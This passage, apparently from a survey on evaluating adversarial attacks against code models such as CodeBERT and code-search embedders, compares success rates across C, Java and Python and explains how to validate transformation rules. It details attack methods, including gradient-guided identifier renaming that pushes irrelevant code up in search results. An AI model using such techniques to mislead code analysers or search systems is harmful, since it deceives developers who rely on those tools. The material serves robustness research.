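Hort and colleagues attribute errors to edge cases that the original researchers seem not to have considered, because they worked with other datasets. For example, some Devign functions contain assembly code, which RoPGen's renaming rule does not handle. If a tool renames `n` in the C code but not in an assembly block that reads it, the block refers to a variable that no longer exists.

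Another rule moves a variable's declaration into the loop that uses it. Suppose a function uses `i` in two loops:

```c
int i;
for (i = 0; i < n; i++) s += a[i];
for (i = 0; i < n; i++) t += b[i];
```

The rule produces:

```c
for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) s += a[i];
for (i = 0; i < n; i++) t += b[i];    // this i has no declaration
```

A C compiler normally rejects the second loop. But if the file has a global variable called `i`, the code compiles and the loop overwrites the global. The same can happen in a Java port with a field called `i`.

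Later projects also reuse rules from earlier ones. Maveli, Vergari and Cohen (2024), in *What can Large Language Models Capture about Code Functional Equivalence?*, used the NatGen package to build SeqCoBench, a benchmark of Python program pairs. They did not check that the transformed programs compile. Their printed example of the loop rule starts with `total = 0, i = 0`, which is a syntax error in Python, though it may only be shorthand. *SCRBench* (2026) then adapted the SeqCoBench catalogue and kept NatGen's `VAR_i` names and always-false guards. The audit covered C and C++ functions, so it does not show that these Python versions are wrong, but a tester who reuses them still needs to check them.

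You can't identify a faulty rule from the victim model's answers. The 16 rules that passed changed the answers of two vulnerability detectors in 49% of cases, so a faulty rule with a similar success rate would not stand out.

### What 20 clean outputs show

Suppose a rule breaks a share e of the programs it rewrites. The chance that 20 randomly chosen outputs are all correct is (1 − e)²⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of e at which that chance falls to 5%:

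(1 − e)²⁰ = 0.05, so e = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139

Even if 20 inspected outputs are all clean, a rule's error rate could still be about 14%. A rule that breaks one program in 20 has a 36% chance of passing this inspection. Hort and colleagues acknowledge that more extensive checks might find faults in the rules they kept.

| Outputs inspected, all correct | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
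| 3 | 63% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

The bound applies to whatever the tester sampled. Rath and colleagues inspected 100 randomly chosen files and found no errors, which gives a bound of 3% for their rules combined. If the files were spread evenly over their seven basic rules, each rule had about 14 files, and the bound for each rule on its own is about 19%.

Reading many outputs by hand takes a long time, and a reader can overlook errors. Automatic checks can cover every output, but each kind misses certain errors.

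### A ladder of checks

The checks below run from the cheapest to the most demanding.

| Check | Can catch | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Parse | A missing bracket | An undeclared variable |
| Compile or type-check | An undeclared variable in C or Java | `<` in place of `<=` |
| Run existing tests | A wrong result on a tested input | A wrong result on any other input |
| Compare outputs on generated inputs | Errors on negative numbers or empty arrays | A difference that only a rare input triggers |
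| Prove equivalence | A difference on any input the proof covers | Cases outside the proof's assumptions |

#### Compiling

Python lacks most of the compile step. This function contains a misspelt name:

```python
limit = 10

def room(used):
    if used > 10:
        return 0
    return limt - used
```

Python compiles `room` even though one path through it uses an undefined name. `room(11)` returns 0, and only a call that reaches that path, such as `room(3)`, raises a `NameError`. C and Java compilers would reject the equivalent code before it ran. A Python tester can get part of this check from a tool such as Pyflakes, which reports undefined names, or mypy, which checks types where the code has annotations. Neither can follow every name or type that a program creates while it runs.

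Java's compiler checks the most, including for unreachable statements and variables that may be used before they have a value. C's compiler accepts many conversions between number types that change the value. Both compilers need the surrounding project, so the compilation check may be missing for isolated functions like Devign's, even in C and Java.

#### Running existing tests

Tests require code that runs. Contest programs often come with test inputs, and large projects often have test suites, but a function cut from its project usually has neither. The dataset can therefore limit which checks are possible as much as the language does.

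Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *A Jagged Frontier*, tested 14 Python rules on three open-source projects. They applied one rule at a time, wherever it fitted, then ran the project's full test suite and compared each test's result with its result on the original code. The suites contained 12,994 tests for SymPy, 10,060 for sqlfluff and 19,917 for xarray. No rule changed the outcome of any test. Because they tested each rule separately, they could have traced any failure to the rule that caused it.

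This is much stronger evidence than a few unit tests. MBPP, the collection of Python problems SeqCoBench is built from, has three tests per problem. Mahmud and colleagues still say their result is not a proof, because it depends on how much of the code the tests cover.

A tester can measure how well a test suite catches errors by planting some in the original programs. SeqCoBench includes suitable edits, such as changing `a + b` to `a - b` or `and` to `or`. If the tests still pass on 30% of the programs with planted errors, passing them is weak evidence that a rule leaves behaviour unchanged.

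Attacks often combine several rules. Mahmud and colleagues tested only one rule at a time, arguing that if each rule preserves behaviour, so does any sequence of them. This argument holds if each rule preserves behaviour on all programs, including those that another rule has already changed. It could fail if a tool collects a program's existing names only once, because two rules that each work alone could then both choose `t` as a new variable. Hooda and colleagues instead require the combined result to pass an equivalence check against the original program.

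#### Generating inputs

When a program has few tests, the tester can generate inputs, run both versions and compare what they do. Mahmud and colleagues define two versions as equivalent if they return the same value or raise the same exception, have the same external effects, and either both halt or both run forever. The tester therefore records results, exceptions, external effects and whether each run halts. Each run has a time limit, since no test can confirm that a program will never stop.

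Random inputs can miss boundary cases. In Java, the condition `n + 1 < n` is true only when `n` is 2147483647, one of about 4.3 billion possible values. A million random integers have roughly a 0.02% chance of including it. The tester should add the largest and smallest values, zero, negative numbers and empty collections by hand.

The difficulties vary by language:

- In C, two versions can print the same answer even though one reads outside an array. Compiling with sanitizers, which add checks for memory errors and undefined behaviour, can expose this.
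- In Java, a method may take objects that the tester has to build before calling it.
- In Python, a function often does not state the types of its arguments, so the generator has to infer them from the tests or from other calls.

Some programs give different results on every run because they use the time, random numbers or, in Python, the order of a set of strings. Running the original program twice before comparing it with the transformed version identifies many of them.

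#### Proving equivalence

A proof can cover every input, but no method can decide equivalence for all pairs of programs, as Maveli and colleagues note. Proofs are more practical for small rules. A tool translates both sides of a rule into logic and uses a solver to search for an input on which they differ. If the solver proves that none exists, the rule is correct under the stated assumptions.

A proof's assumptions may not hold after a port. For example, a proof that `x + 0` equals `x` for integers does not cover Java or Python strings. It also does not show that the tool applies the rule correctly.

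Tools such as CBMC for C and JBMC for Java can check small programs up to a fixed number of loop iterations. Python is harder to check because an operator's meaning can depend on the class of its operands at run time. A proof for Python usually has to assume specific types, which limits where the tester can use the rule.

### Checking automatically written rules

Language models can now write code transformation rules faster than people can inspect them. *Code Transformation Rule Synthesis using LLMs* (2026) tested three models on six benchmarks and found that the models usually wrote rules with valid syntax. Whether the rules worked depended heavily on how complex the change was, and the paper recommends using such rules in a process that includes review.

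Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Static Application Security Testing Tools for Rust*, built a pipeline that runs programs before accepting a rule. Their tool, TRUST, tests security scanners for the Rust language by rewriting programs and checking whether the scanners' warnings change. It prepares its rules as follows:

1. GPT-5.3 reads the Rust language reference in 121 parts and proposes rules, each with code to apply it.
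2. If that code has errors, the model gets up to ten attempts to repair it.
3. TRUST applies each rule to short contest programs, then compiles and runs the original and rewritten versions on the same inputs.
4. It discards the rule if a rewritten program fails to compile or gives a different output on any input.
5. It removes duplicate rules.

The model proposed 163 rules. Checking equivalence and removing duplicates left 31, and the researchers then removed further duplicates and trivial rules by hand, leaving 17.

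Of the 28 explained failures of the equivalence check, twelve involved closures, which are functions that can use variables from the surrounding code. Nine rules produced invalid syntax, four changed a name's scope or binding, and three mishandled ownership, attributes or the evaluation of expressions. If there were no other failures, about 17% of the proposed rules were faulty and most of the other discarded rules were duplicates.

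The paper's example of a trivial rule that passed the automatic check is changing `42u32` to `0x42u32`. In hexadecimal, 42 is `0x2A`, while `0x42` is 66, so the rule as printed changes the number. This may be a misprint. If it is not, the check accepted a rule that changes behaviour, and the researchers removed it only because they considered it trivial.

TRUST used the 17 rules to produce 88,453 programs and found 46 faults in six scanners. Developers have confirmed 17 of the faults. The researchers found no false alarms among TRUST's reports, compared with six for Statfier, an older tool with handwritten rules. This suggests the checks removed most harmful rules, although the two tools also used different transformations.

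The same pipeline would work for Java with few changes. In Python, the compile step would catch fewer errors, so the contest inputs would need to reach every rewritten line.

For rules about short expressions, a solver can replace the sample inputs. *Equality saturation theory exploration à la carte* (2026) tested rules that a language model had written for Halide, a language for image processing, and found 36 of 977 (3.7%) to be wrong. *ForTress* (2026), which translates Fortran to Python, describes a 2015 system that checked more than 300 optimisation rules written by human experts for the LLVM compiler and found eight incorrect ones. *ForTress* itself runs programs to give the model concrete feedback and uses formal reasoning to check whether a rule holds beyond the examples.

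### Correcting the success rate

Suppose an attack starts with 1,000 correctly classified programs and reports success on 500 of them, or 50%. The tester then finds that a fifth of the 500 successful rewrites, 100 programs, no longer behave like the originals. Only 400 successes are valid, so the true success rate is 40%:

50% × (1 − 0.20) = 40%

*Adversarial Robustness of Deep Code Comment Generation* uses a similar correction, multiplying the relative drop in the model's score by the share of generated examples that compile. The attack covers Java and Python, but compiling successfully means less in Python because its compiler catches fewer errors.

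The correction should use the share of invalid programs among the successes, not among all rewritten programs. Suppose 50 of 1,000 rewrites (5%) are invalid, and the model's answer changes for 10% of the valid rewrites and 40% of the invalid ones. The attack then reports 115 successes, of which 20 (17%) are invalid. Invalid rewrites can easily have the higher success rate, since a broken program may differ more from the original than a valid one does.

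Inspecting a sample of successes also leaves some uncertainty. If an attack reports 50% success and 20 randomly chosen successes are all valid, up to 14% of the successes could still be invalid, so the true rate could be as low as 43%.

When programs can be run, the tester can check all of them by running them. *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* includes such a check for its attack, Strike, on programs from Juliet, a collection of small test cases with known flaws. For its other two tasks, clone detection and code summarisation, the only evidence of validity came from static checks, similarity scores and human ratings.

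### When a small change in behaviour is acceptable

Some researchers reject strict equivalence as a requirement. A person can recognise a sorting function with a small bug or a missing bracket, so a good model arguably should too. *CodeAttack* (2022) defends its edits similarly, saying it is concerned with how people understand code rather than whether the code compiles or runs. Three annotators judged 60% of its Java outputs and 76.19% of its Python outputs to be syntactically correct.

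The argument is reasonable if the correct answer stays the same after the edit. That depends on the task:

| Task | Does the correct answer survive a small change in behaviour? |
|---|---|
| Authorship attribution | Usually, because a different error message does not change who wrote the rest of the file |
| Summarisation and method naming | Often, if the function's main purpose stays the same |
| Functionality classification | Yes if the label means the problem attempted, but not always if it means the problem solved |
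| Clone detection | Depends on the definition of a clone |
| Vulnerability detection | Only if the change neither removes the flaw nor adds one |
| Defect prediction | Often not, because the change may itself be a defect |
| Equivalence checking | No |

Maveli and colleagues distinguish type-3 code clones, which may have added, deleted or changed statements, from type-4 clones, which behave identically but have different code. If a small bug is introduced into one of a pair of programs, the two may still be type-3 clones, but they are no longer type-4 clones.

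TRUST and Strike both require a transformation to preserve only the behaviour relevant to the task. In vulnerability detection, changing the text of a log message would normally be acceptable because the correct answer stays the same. But if `n` is the length of an array, changing `i < n` to `i <= n` in a C loop can make the program read past the end, and a detector that then changes its answer from "safe" to "vulnerable" is right.

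SeqCoBench shows the opposite problem, in which models fail to respond to small changes that matter. It tests whether models can tell if two Python programs are equivalent. Many of its non-equivalent pairs differ by one operator, so a model that ignored every small edit would fail. Most of the language models tested did no better than simple measures of text similarity.

A tester who allows changes in behaviour should show that the original label still applies to each edited program, for example by asking annotators who have not seen the model's answer. The tester should report these results separately from those for equivalent programs, because they measure whether a model tolerates small changes in behaviour as well as changes in form.

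## Measuring attack success in three languages

The best-known attack results cover C, Java and Python, but they can't be used to compare the languages because each was tested on a different task. *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* tested ALERT on vulnerability prediction in C, clone detection in Java and authorship attribution in Python. Tian and colleagues kept those pairings of language and task when they evaluated CODA, and added two tasks in C and C++. *Adversarial Attacks on Code Models with Discriminative Graph Patterns* (Nguyen, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) used the same three pairings to test GraphCodeAttack, which inserts dead code built from syntax-tree patterns associated with particular model predictions.

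### One task for each language

The table gives the success rates that Tian and colleagues report against CodeBERT, with the model's accuracy on unmodified code.

| Task | Language | Accuracy | CARROT | ALERT | CODA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability prediction | C | 63.76% | 33.72% | 53.62% | 89.58% |
| Functionality classification | C | 98.18% | 44.15% | 10.04% | 56.74% |
| Defect prediction | C/C++ | 84.37% | 71.59% | 65.15% | 95.18% |
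| Clone detection | Java | 96.97% | 20.78% | 27.79% | 44.65% |
| Authorship attribution | Python | 90.35% | 44.44% | 35.78% | 79.05% |

ALERT's success rate ranges from 10.04% to 65.15% across the C and C++ tasks. Its rates on the Java inputs (27.79%) and the Python inputs (35.78%) fall well within that range, so these figures are not evidence that ALERT works better or worse in Java or Python than in C.

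CARROT and CODA fit this pattern less well. Their Python rates are inside the C range, but their Java rates are below their rates on every C task. With GraphCodeBERT as the victim, all three attacks do worst on the Java task, and CARROT's Python rate of 31.68% is also below its lowest C rate, 37.40%. Java code may be harder to attack, or the Java task, clone detection, may be harder to attack in any language. The experiment has only one Java task, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

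The models' accuracy also differs between the rows. ALERT generally succeeds less often on tasks where CodeBERT is more accurate, and only the two tasks with the lowest accuracy are out of order. This may be partly because a less accurate model makes more lucky guesses, which are easy to overturn. Five tasks are too few to establish the pattern, and CODA follows it less closely. Still, a tester who compares languages should use models of similar accuracy.

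The table supports comparisons between attacks within a row, because the language, task and model stay the same. CODA has the highest success rate in all five rows.

### Several tasks in one language

Zhang and colleagues tested RNNS on two datasets for each language. They fine-tuned three models on each of the six datasets, which gave them 18 victim models. The table shows how often RNNS succeeded.

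| Dataset and task | Language | CodeBERT | GraphCodeBERT | CodeT5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devign, vulnerability prediction | C | 69.18% | 81.63% | 89.45% |
| C1000, problem classification | C | 72.96% | 72.23% | 59.00% |
| BigCloneBench, clone detection | Java | 46.50% | 41.28% | 39.61% |
| Java250, problem classification | Java | 75.12% | 72.30% | 63.80% |
| Google Code Jam, authorship | Python | 73.39% | 80.39% | 71.79% |
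| Python800, problem classification | Python | 77.88% | 71.42% | 69.07% |

In Java, attacks succeed 24 to 31 percentage points more often on problem classification than on clone detection, depending on the model. Success rates on the three problem-classification datasets differ by only 1 to 10 points, and no language has the highest rate on all three models. The low Java rates for CARROT and CODA are therefore probably due more to clone detection, or to BigCloneBench, than to Java.

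Even the three classification datasets differ in more than language. The model classifies programs by problem, with 250 possible problems in Java, 800 in Python and 1,000 in C. The training set has 48,000 programs in Java and 320,000 in C. CodeBERT's accuracy on unmodified code is about 97% in Java, 96% in Python and 83% in C.

An attack's success rate can differ greatly between datasets, even when the language and type of task are the same. In two experiments, ALERT attacked CodeBERT on the task of identifying which problem a C program solves. It succeeded on 10.04% of programs from Open Judge in Tian and colleagues' experiment and on 53.50% of programs from C1000 in the RNNS experiment. Open Judge has 104 problems, while C1000 has 1,000, and CodeBERT was much more accurate on Open Judge, which may explain some of the difference.

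Du and colleagues used Java for all three tasks in their main comparison of attacks. They added two attacks, WIR-Random and StyleTransfer, to the familiar ones. WIR-Random replaces identifiers with random names, starting with the most influential. StyleTransfer combines structural rewrites and insertions from earlier work, such as exchanging loops, reordering statements and adding dead code. The table gives their success rates against CodeBERT.

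| Attack | Clone detection | Vulnerability detection | Code summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHM | 47.13% | 57.12% | 93.80% |
| WIR-Random | 35.00% | 18.17% | 79.84% |
| ACCENT | 21.58% | 31.10% | 64.85% |
| ALERT | 14.48% | 4.23% | 48.58% |
| StyleTransfer | 0.42% | 21.97% | 29.97% |

StyleTransfer's structural rules rarely succeed on clone detection in Java, but on vulnerability detection in the same language they succeed more often than ALERT or WIR-Random. Du and colleagues suggest that clone detectors learn to ignore structural changes because their training data includes clones that differ in similar ways. Testing on a single task can therefore mislead someone porting structural rules.

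The summarisation column also uses a different definition of success. A summary has no single correct wording, so Du and colleagues counted an attack as successful when the new summary's BLEU score, a measure of word overlap with the reference summary, fell to 0. This excludes summaries that become misleading but still score above 0, whereas an attack on a classifier only has to change the label.

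In vulnerability detection across the papers, ALERT succeeded on 53.62% of the C functions in Devign but only 4.23% of the Java functions in the OWASP benchmark. On Juliet, another Java benchmark, Du and colleagues measured a success rate of 0.14%. This gap between C and Java could reflect how difficult the data is for the model, even if the language has no effect. CodeBERT classified 98.70% of the OWASP test functions correctly, compared with 63.76% for Devign. OWASP and Juliet are test suites designed for evaluating security tools, while Devign contains functions from two real projects.

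### Repeated measurements of the same attack

Research groups have also obtained different results for the same attack on the same tasks. Nguyen and colleagues reran CARROT on three of the tasks that Tian and colleagues used. The table gives both groups' results against CodeBERT.

| Task | Language | Tian and colleagues | Nguyen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability prediction | C | 33.72% | 62.0% |
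| Clone detection | Java | 20.78% | 10.8% |
| Authorship attribution | Python | 44.44% | 48.5% |

Tian and colleagues found that CARROT's success rate was 13 points lower in Java than in C, while Nguyen and colleagues found it was 51 points lower. They also disagree on Python, where Tian and colleagues found a higher rate than in C and Nguyen and colleagues a lower one. Both groups had to extend CARROT to new languages, and Nguyen and colleagues used only a version that renames identifiers at random. Differences in how they ported or configured the attack could therefore look like differences between languages.

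ALERT's results are more consistent, with one exception. For CodeBERT on BigCloneBench, the original paper reports 27.79%, the RNNS paper 28.67% and Nguyen and colleagues 27.3%, but Du and colleagues report 14.48% on the same filtered version of the dataset. The CODA table also lists 27.79%, but this is probably not an independent measurement, because Tian and colleagues' ALERT figures match the original paper's to two decimal places on all three tasks the papers share.

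The names an attack may choose from can affect its success rate even more. On Python authorship attribution, MHM succeeded against CodeBERT 19.27% of the time when the ALERT researchers limited it to ALERT's candidate names, and 64.70% of the time in the RNNS experiment, where it used its own. The two groups reported different accuracies for their victim models, so the names may not account for the whole difference.

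Small test sets add further uncertainty. The Python authorship test set has only 132 files, and ALERT's success rate counts only those that the model classifies correctly and that contain at least one local variable. The published rates fit a base of 109 programs, since 39 successes out of 109 give ALERT's Python rate of 35.78%. The 95% interval for that rate runs from about 27% to 45%, which just includes ALERT's Java rate of 27.79%. Chance could therefore explain the apparent difference between Java and Python, and the two rates also come from different tasks.

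### How applicability changes the success rate

A rule that applies to fewer programs in one language will usually have a lower success rate there, even if the models are equally sensitive to it. In an invented example, a rule changes the model's answer on 30% of the programs it can rewrite, in both C and Python. It can rewrite 70% of the C programs but only 20% of the Python programs, so its success rate over all programs is 21% in C and 6% in Python.

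| | C | Python |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly classified programs | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Programs the rule can rewrite | 700 | 200 |
| Programs on which the answer changes | 210 | 60 |
| Success among applicable programs | 30% | 30% |
| Overall success | 21% | 6% |

The overall rate is the product of two others:

overall success = applicability × success among applicable programs

The overall success rate is therefore 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21 for C and 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06 for Python. Someone who saw only these rates might conclude that the Python model was more than three times as robust. Equal overall rates can be just as misleading. If a rule applied to 30% of Java programs and changed the answer on 70% of those, its overall success rate would be 21%, the same as in C.

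The overall rate helps estimate how much damage an attacker could do with the rule. The success rate among applicable programs is better for comparing how sensitive the models are to the rule, but it can still mislead because programs that contain a certain construct may differ from the rest. For example, Python programs with a `while` loop to rewrite may be longer than average or use less common algorithms.

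Published success rates differ in whether they count programs that the attack cannot transform. ALERT's rate excludes programs without a local variable, and Du and colleagues skip programs without identifiers when they test renaming attacks. Tian and colleagues divide by all correctly classified inputs. The choice makes little difference for renaming, which applies to almost every program, but it can greatly change the rate for a structural rule.

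Tian and colleagues measured how much each part of CODA contributes. Against CodeBERT, the full attack succeeded 73.04% of the time on average, compared with 62.73% without its structural rules and 35.14% without renaming. They suggest that renaming contributes more because it applies to every input, while some structural rules do not. Their averages combine all five tasks, so they cannot show whether the structural rules contribute less in Python, where fewer of them work.

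### What to report for each language

A tester should report the following figures separately for C, Java and Python, along with the number of programs behind each percentage.

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Applicability | Share of correctly classified programs that the rule can rewrite in at least one place |
| Validity | Share of successful rewrites that pass the behaviour check |
| Success among applicable programs | Share of rewritable programs for which the attack finds a valid adversarial example |
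| Queries used | Number of times the attack runs the model on each program, and the maximum allowed |
| Edit size | Number and share of tokens or identifiers that the attack changes |
| Truncation | Share of programs longer than the model's input limit, before and after the edit |

It also helps to report applicability alongside the number of places the rule can change in a typical program. Du and colleagues found that attacks generally succeed more often on programs with more identifiers. Renaming could have 100% applicability in two languages even if programs in one typically have twice as many names to change.

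Validity figures are comparable only if the checks are equally strict. If the C and Java programs have to pass tests but the Python programs only have to parse, more broken programs will count as successes in Python.

#### Queries

Average query counts are hard to interpret on their own because most attacks stop as soon as they succeed. In Du and colleagues' experiments, the attacks averaged 366 queries per program on code summarisation, where they succeeded most often, and 1,079 on clone detection. The summarisation average is lower because the attacks succeeded earlier, so it does not imply a smaller query budget.

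The budget can also vary with the code. ALERT's genetic algorithm runs for up to five rounds per variable, or ten rounds in total if that is more, so a program with four variables gets up to 20 rounds and one with twelve gets up to 60. If programs in one language tend to have more variables, ALERT can search longer in that language. A tester can avoid this by setting the same maximum number of queries in every language and reporting the success rate at several points, such as 100, 500 and 2,000 queries.

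Time limits can cause a similar problem. Nguyen and colleagues stopped each attack after 100 seconds because GraphCodeAttack has to run a second model to fill in its dead code. A time limit would favour whichever language has the faster parser or shorter programs.

#### Edit size

The number of changed tokens and their share of the program can lead to opposite conclusions about which edits are larger. Against CodeBERT, GraphCodeAttack inserted an average of 56 tokens into the C functions for vulnerability prediction and 90 into the Python files for authorship attribution. The average change rate was still higher for C, at 57.0% compared with 13.6% for Python, because the C functions are much shorter.

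The same limit on a renaming can also allow different amounts of change. Under the RNNS limit on name length, a one-letter name can quadruple in length, while a six-letter name can grow by at most half. Against CodeBERT, the names that RNNS replaced averaged 1.50 characters in Python800, 2.35 in Java250 and 6.12 in BigCloneBench. Average name length differs more between the two Java datasets, Java250 and BigCloneBench, than between Java250 and Python800, so it also depends heavily on where the code comes from.

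#### Truncation

The ALERT experiments limit CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT to 512 input tokens. Renaming a variable that appears only after that point leaves the model's input unchanged, so it cannot change the answer. A rule can therefore apply to a program without giving the attack any chance of success. If more Python files than C functions exceed the limit, renaming may look weaker in Python for this reason alone.

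Insertions can push original code out of the model's input. Suppose a program has 500 tokens and the attack inserts 90 near the beginning. The new program has 590 tokens, so a model limited to 512 no longer sees the last 78. If its answer changes, the missing code may be the cause. The tester can check by removing the same 78 tokens from the end of the original program and running the model on what remains. If the answer still changes, the insertion may have worked only by displacing that code.

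Renaming can also lengthen the input, because models split long or unusual names into several tokens. The added length also depends on the language. A Java print statement starts with `System.out.println`, which usually takes more tokens than Python's `print`, so inserting the same message can push more of a Java program past the model's input limit. To show these effects, a tester can report success rates separately for programs that fit within the limit both before and after the edit.

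## What comparisons on the same task show

A matched comparison keeps the task, the model and the attack fixed and changes only the language. Attacks on method naming, comment generation and code search come close to this for Java and Python, and the code-search attack also covers C++. The programs in each language usually come from different sources, so a difference in results may still be due to the data.

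### Method naming in Java and Python

Ramakrishnan and colleagues used the same eight rules in Java and Python to attack a token-based seq2seq model and code2seq, which reads paths through a method's syntax tree. They trained each model separately on each of four datasets, using 150,000 methods for training and 20,000 for testing. The attack tries each rule once on a test method, uses gradients to choose the new name or string, and keeps the version that most increases the model's error.

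The table gives the F1 scores before and after the attack, with the share of the original score that each model lost.

| Dataset | Language | seq2seq | Share lost | code2seq | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeSearchNet | Java | 32.3 to 17.2 | 47% | 39.2 to 19.6 | 50% |
| CodeSearchNet | Python | 28.9 to 16.2 | 44% | 37.4 to 21.0 | 44% |
| java-small | Java | 37.8 to 23.3 | 38% | 41.4 to 24.6 | 41% |
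| Py150 | Python | 34.3 to 22.0 | 36% | 39.7 to 23.7 | 40% |

On CodeSearchNet, both models lose a slightly larger share of their score in Java than in Python. The choice of dataset matters more. Seq2seq's loss differs by 9 points between the two Java datasets (47% on CodeSearchNet and 38% on java-small), but by only 3 points between Java and Python on CodeSearchNet. A tester who compared java-small with the Python part of CodeSearchNet would conclude that Python models are easier to fool.

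Which language has the larger loss also depends on how strong the attack is. When the attack fills in random names and strings, code2seq loses 30% of its CodeSearchNet score in Java and 33% in Python. When it applies five rules in a row and chooses the names and strings by gradient, the losses are 69% in Java and 58% in Python.

Some of the setup still differs between the languages. Besides using Spoon for Java and Astor for Python, Ramakrishnan and colleagues needed a separate program for each language to extract the tree paths for code2seq. They changed the Python extractor to make it more like the Java one. They tested the rules individually only on java-small, so the rules that reduce performance most in Java may not be the ones that do so in Python.

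Srikant and colleagues used six of the eight rules against a seq2seq model, with Python programs from Py150 and Java programs from a different collection. They attacked only methods whose full names the model had predicted correctly, about 2,800 in Python and 2,300 in Java. Their success rate is the share of correctly predicted words that the model gets wrong after the attack.

| Places changed | How the attack chooses them | Python | Java |
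|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | At random | 19.87% | 22.93% |
| 1 | By optimisation | 30.25% | 29.08% |
| 5 | At random | 37.50% | 33.16% |
| 5 | By optimisation | 51.68% | 40.53% |

All four attacks optimise the new tokens. With one change, the attack success rates for Python and Java are within about 3 points of each other, and which is higher depends on how the attack chooses where to make the change. With five optimised changes, the rate is 11 points higher for Python. After one optimised change, the F1 score falls from 100 to 69.52 in Python and to 63.90 in Java, so Java looks weaker by F1 even though the attack succeeds slightly less often on it.

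Choosing well where to change the code helped in both languages, but more in Python. Srikant and colleagues report an improvement of about 1.5 times, which matches their Python result for one change. The same comparison in Java gives about 1.3 times.

### Comment generation

ACCENT, the renaming attack in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Code Comment Generation*, targets models that write a comment for a method. It finds the five names closest in meaning to each identifier, tests how much each name lowers the quality of the comment, and replaces the most influential identifiers. The table shows BLEU scores before and after ACCENT renames at most two identifiers per program.

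| Model | Java | Share lost | Python | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 35.47 to 13.08 | 63% | 30.83 to 18.30 | 41% |
| Transformer | 44.58 to 13.23 | 70% | 33.15 to 18.87 | 43% |
| GNN, which reads code as a graph | 39.41 to 16.44 | 58% | 31.24 to 19.38 | 38% |
| CSCG, trained to write both code and comments | 42.39 to 8.85 | 79% | 30.82 to 11.90 | 61% |
| Rencos, which looks up similar code | 44.00 to 40.68 | 8% | 33.34 to 31.02 | 7% |

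Four of the five models lose a much larger share of their score in Java than in Python. This difference is more consistent than the one in method naming, but it depends partly on the attack. When the researchers adapted MHM to the same task, the LSTM lost 42% of its score in Java and 40% in Python. ACCENT's more careful choice of names therefore made a large difference to the LSTM in Java and almost none in Python.

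The training data also come from separate collections, with 69,708 examples for Java and 50,400 for Python. In the Java data, the correct comment is the first sentence of the method's documentation, while the Python data use the comments supplied with the code, which may follow another style. The Java models also start with higher scores, so their scores can drop by more.

*CodeAttack* covers more languages, but only its summarisation task allows a comparison between several of them: Java, Python and PHP. Its other tasks are translation between Java and C#, and bug repair in Java alone. Its edits can add or remove an operator, so they may change what the program does. Annotators also judged fewer of its outputs to be syntactically correct in Java than in Python, so a difference in results between those languages could partly reflect how often the attack breaks the code.

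### Code search on the same problems

*Vulnerable Code Search*, from August 2026, includes a more closely matched comparison between languages. It uses HumanEval-X, which contains solutions to the same 164 problems in Python, C++, Java, JavaScript and Go.

A code-search model turns a query and each program into vectors, then ranks the programs by how similar their vectors are to the query's. The attack renames identifiers in an irrelevant program to make it look relevant. For the query "fastest way to load data", it renames `write_fits`, a Python function that writes data to a file, to `load_fast`, and also renames the function's variables. In one version of the attack, this raises the function's similarity to the query from 0.26 to 0.68 on the small model CodeT5+ and from 0.02 to 0.47 on the much larger Nomic-embed-code.

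#### How the attack chooses names

The attack replaces the tokens that make up each name. It estimates the benefit of replacing token t with token t′ as

influence = (e(t′) − e(t)) · g

where e(t) is the model's vector for the token. The vector g is the gradient of the similarity score, added up over every place where the token occurs in that identifier. If g is (2, 1) and the replacement changes the token's vector by (0.1, 0.3), the estimated gain is 2 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.3 = 0.5.

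The attack adds a bonus for tokens that resemble a word in the query:

score = influence + 0.1 × (similarity to the closest query token)

It then applies the highest-scoring replacements, subject to three restrictions:

- Every occurrence of an identifier gets the same new name.
- Different identifiers get different new names.
- A new name has at least as many underscores or capital letters as the old one, so that it keeps roughly the same style.

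After five rounds, the attack keeps whichever version is most similar to the query, including the original if no renaming helped.

The method needs a parser for each language. The researchers used Python's `ast`, Clang for C++ and tree-sitter for the other three languages. After renaming, they parsed the code again and required the syntax tree to keep its structure. Neither check would catch a Python variable renamed to `len` in a function that calls `len()`. HumanEval-X has unit tests that could expose such errors.

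#### Results in Python, C++ and Java

The researchers optimised the names on CodeT5+, then gave the same renamed programs to two larger models, OASIS and Nomic-embed-code. The table shows the average increase in similarity, multiplied by 100.

| Language | CodeT5+ (surrogate) | OASIS | Nomic-embed-code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 27.70 | 12.41 | 26.47 |
| C++ | 24.40 | 14.46 | 26.13 |
| Java | 24.10 | 15.41 | 28.10 |

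No language is the easiest to attack on all three models. Python has the largest increase in similarity on CodeT5+ and the smallest on OASIS. The languages differ by at most 3.6 points on any model, while the models differ by up to 15 points within a language. The attack raised similarity for at least 97.7% of the pairs in every cell of the table.

Each language has 26,896 query-program pairs. The paper calls them mismatched, but 26,896 is 164 × 164, which would include each query's correct solution. Those 164 pairs would be only 0.6% of the total, so they could hardly change the averages.

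#### Why two other datasets suggest a larger gap

The same paper also tested CosQA, a Python dataset, and CLARC, whose programs it lists as C++. The attack looks much stronger in Python on these datasets. The table compares this gap with the one on HumanEval-X, for attacks that again use CodeT5+ to choose the names.

| Model | CosQA (Python) | CLARC (C++) | Python lead | Python lead on HumanEval-X |
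|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5+ | 38.86 | 26.60 | 12.26 | 3.30 |
| OASIS | 18.15 | 13.10 | 5.05 | −2.05 |
| Nomic-embed-code | 39.25 | 24.66 | 14.59 | 0.34 |

When the programs in both languages solve the same problems, most of Python's lead disappears, and on OASIS it reverses. The original gap is therefore probably due more to differences between the queries and programs in CosQA and CLARC than to the languages themselves.

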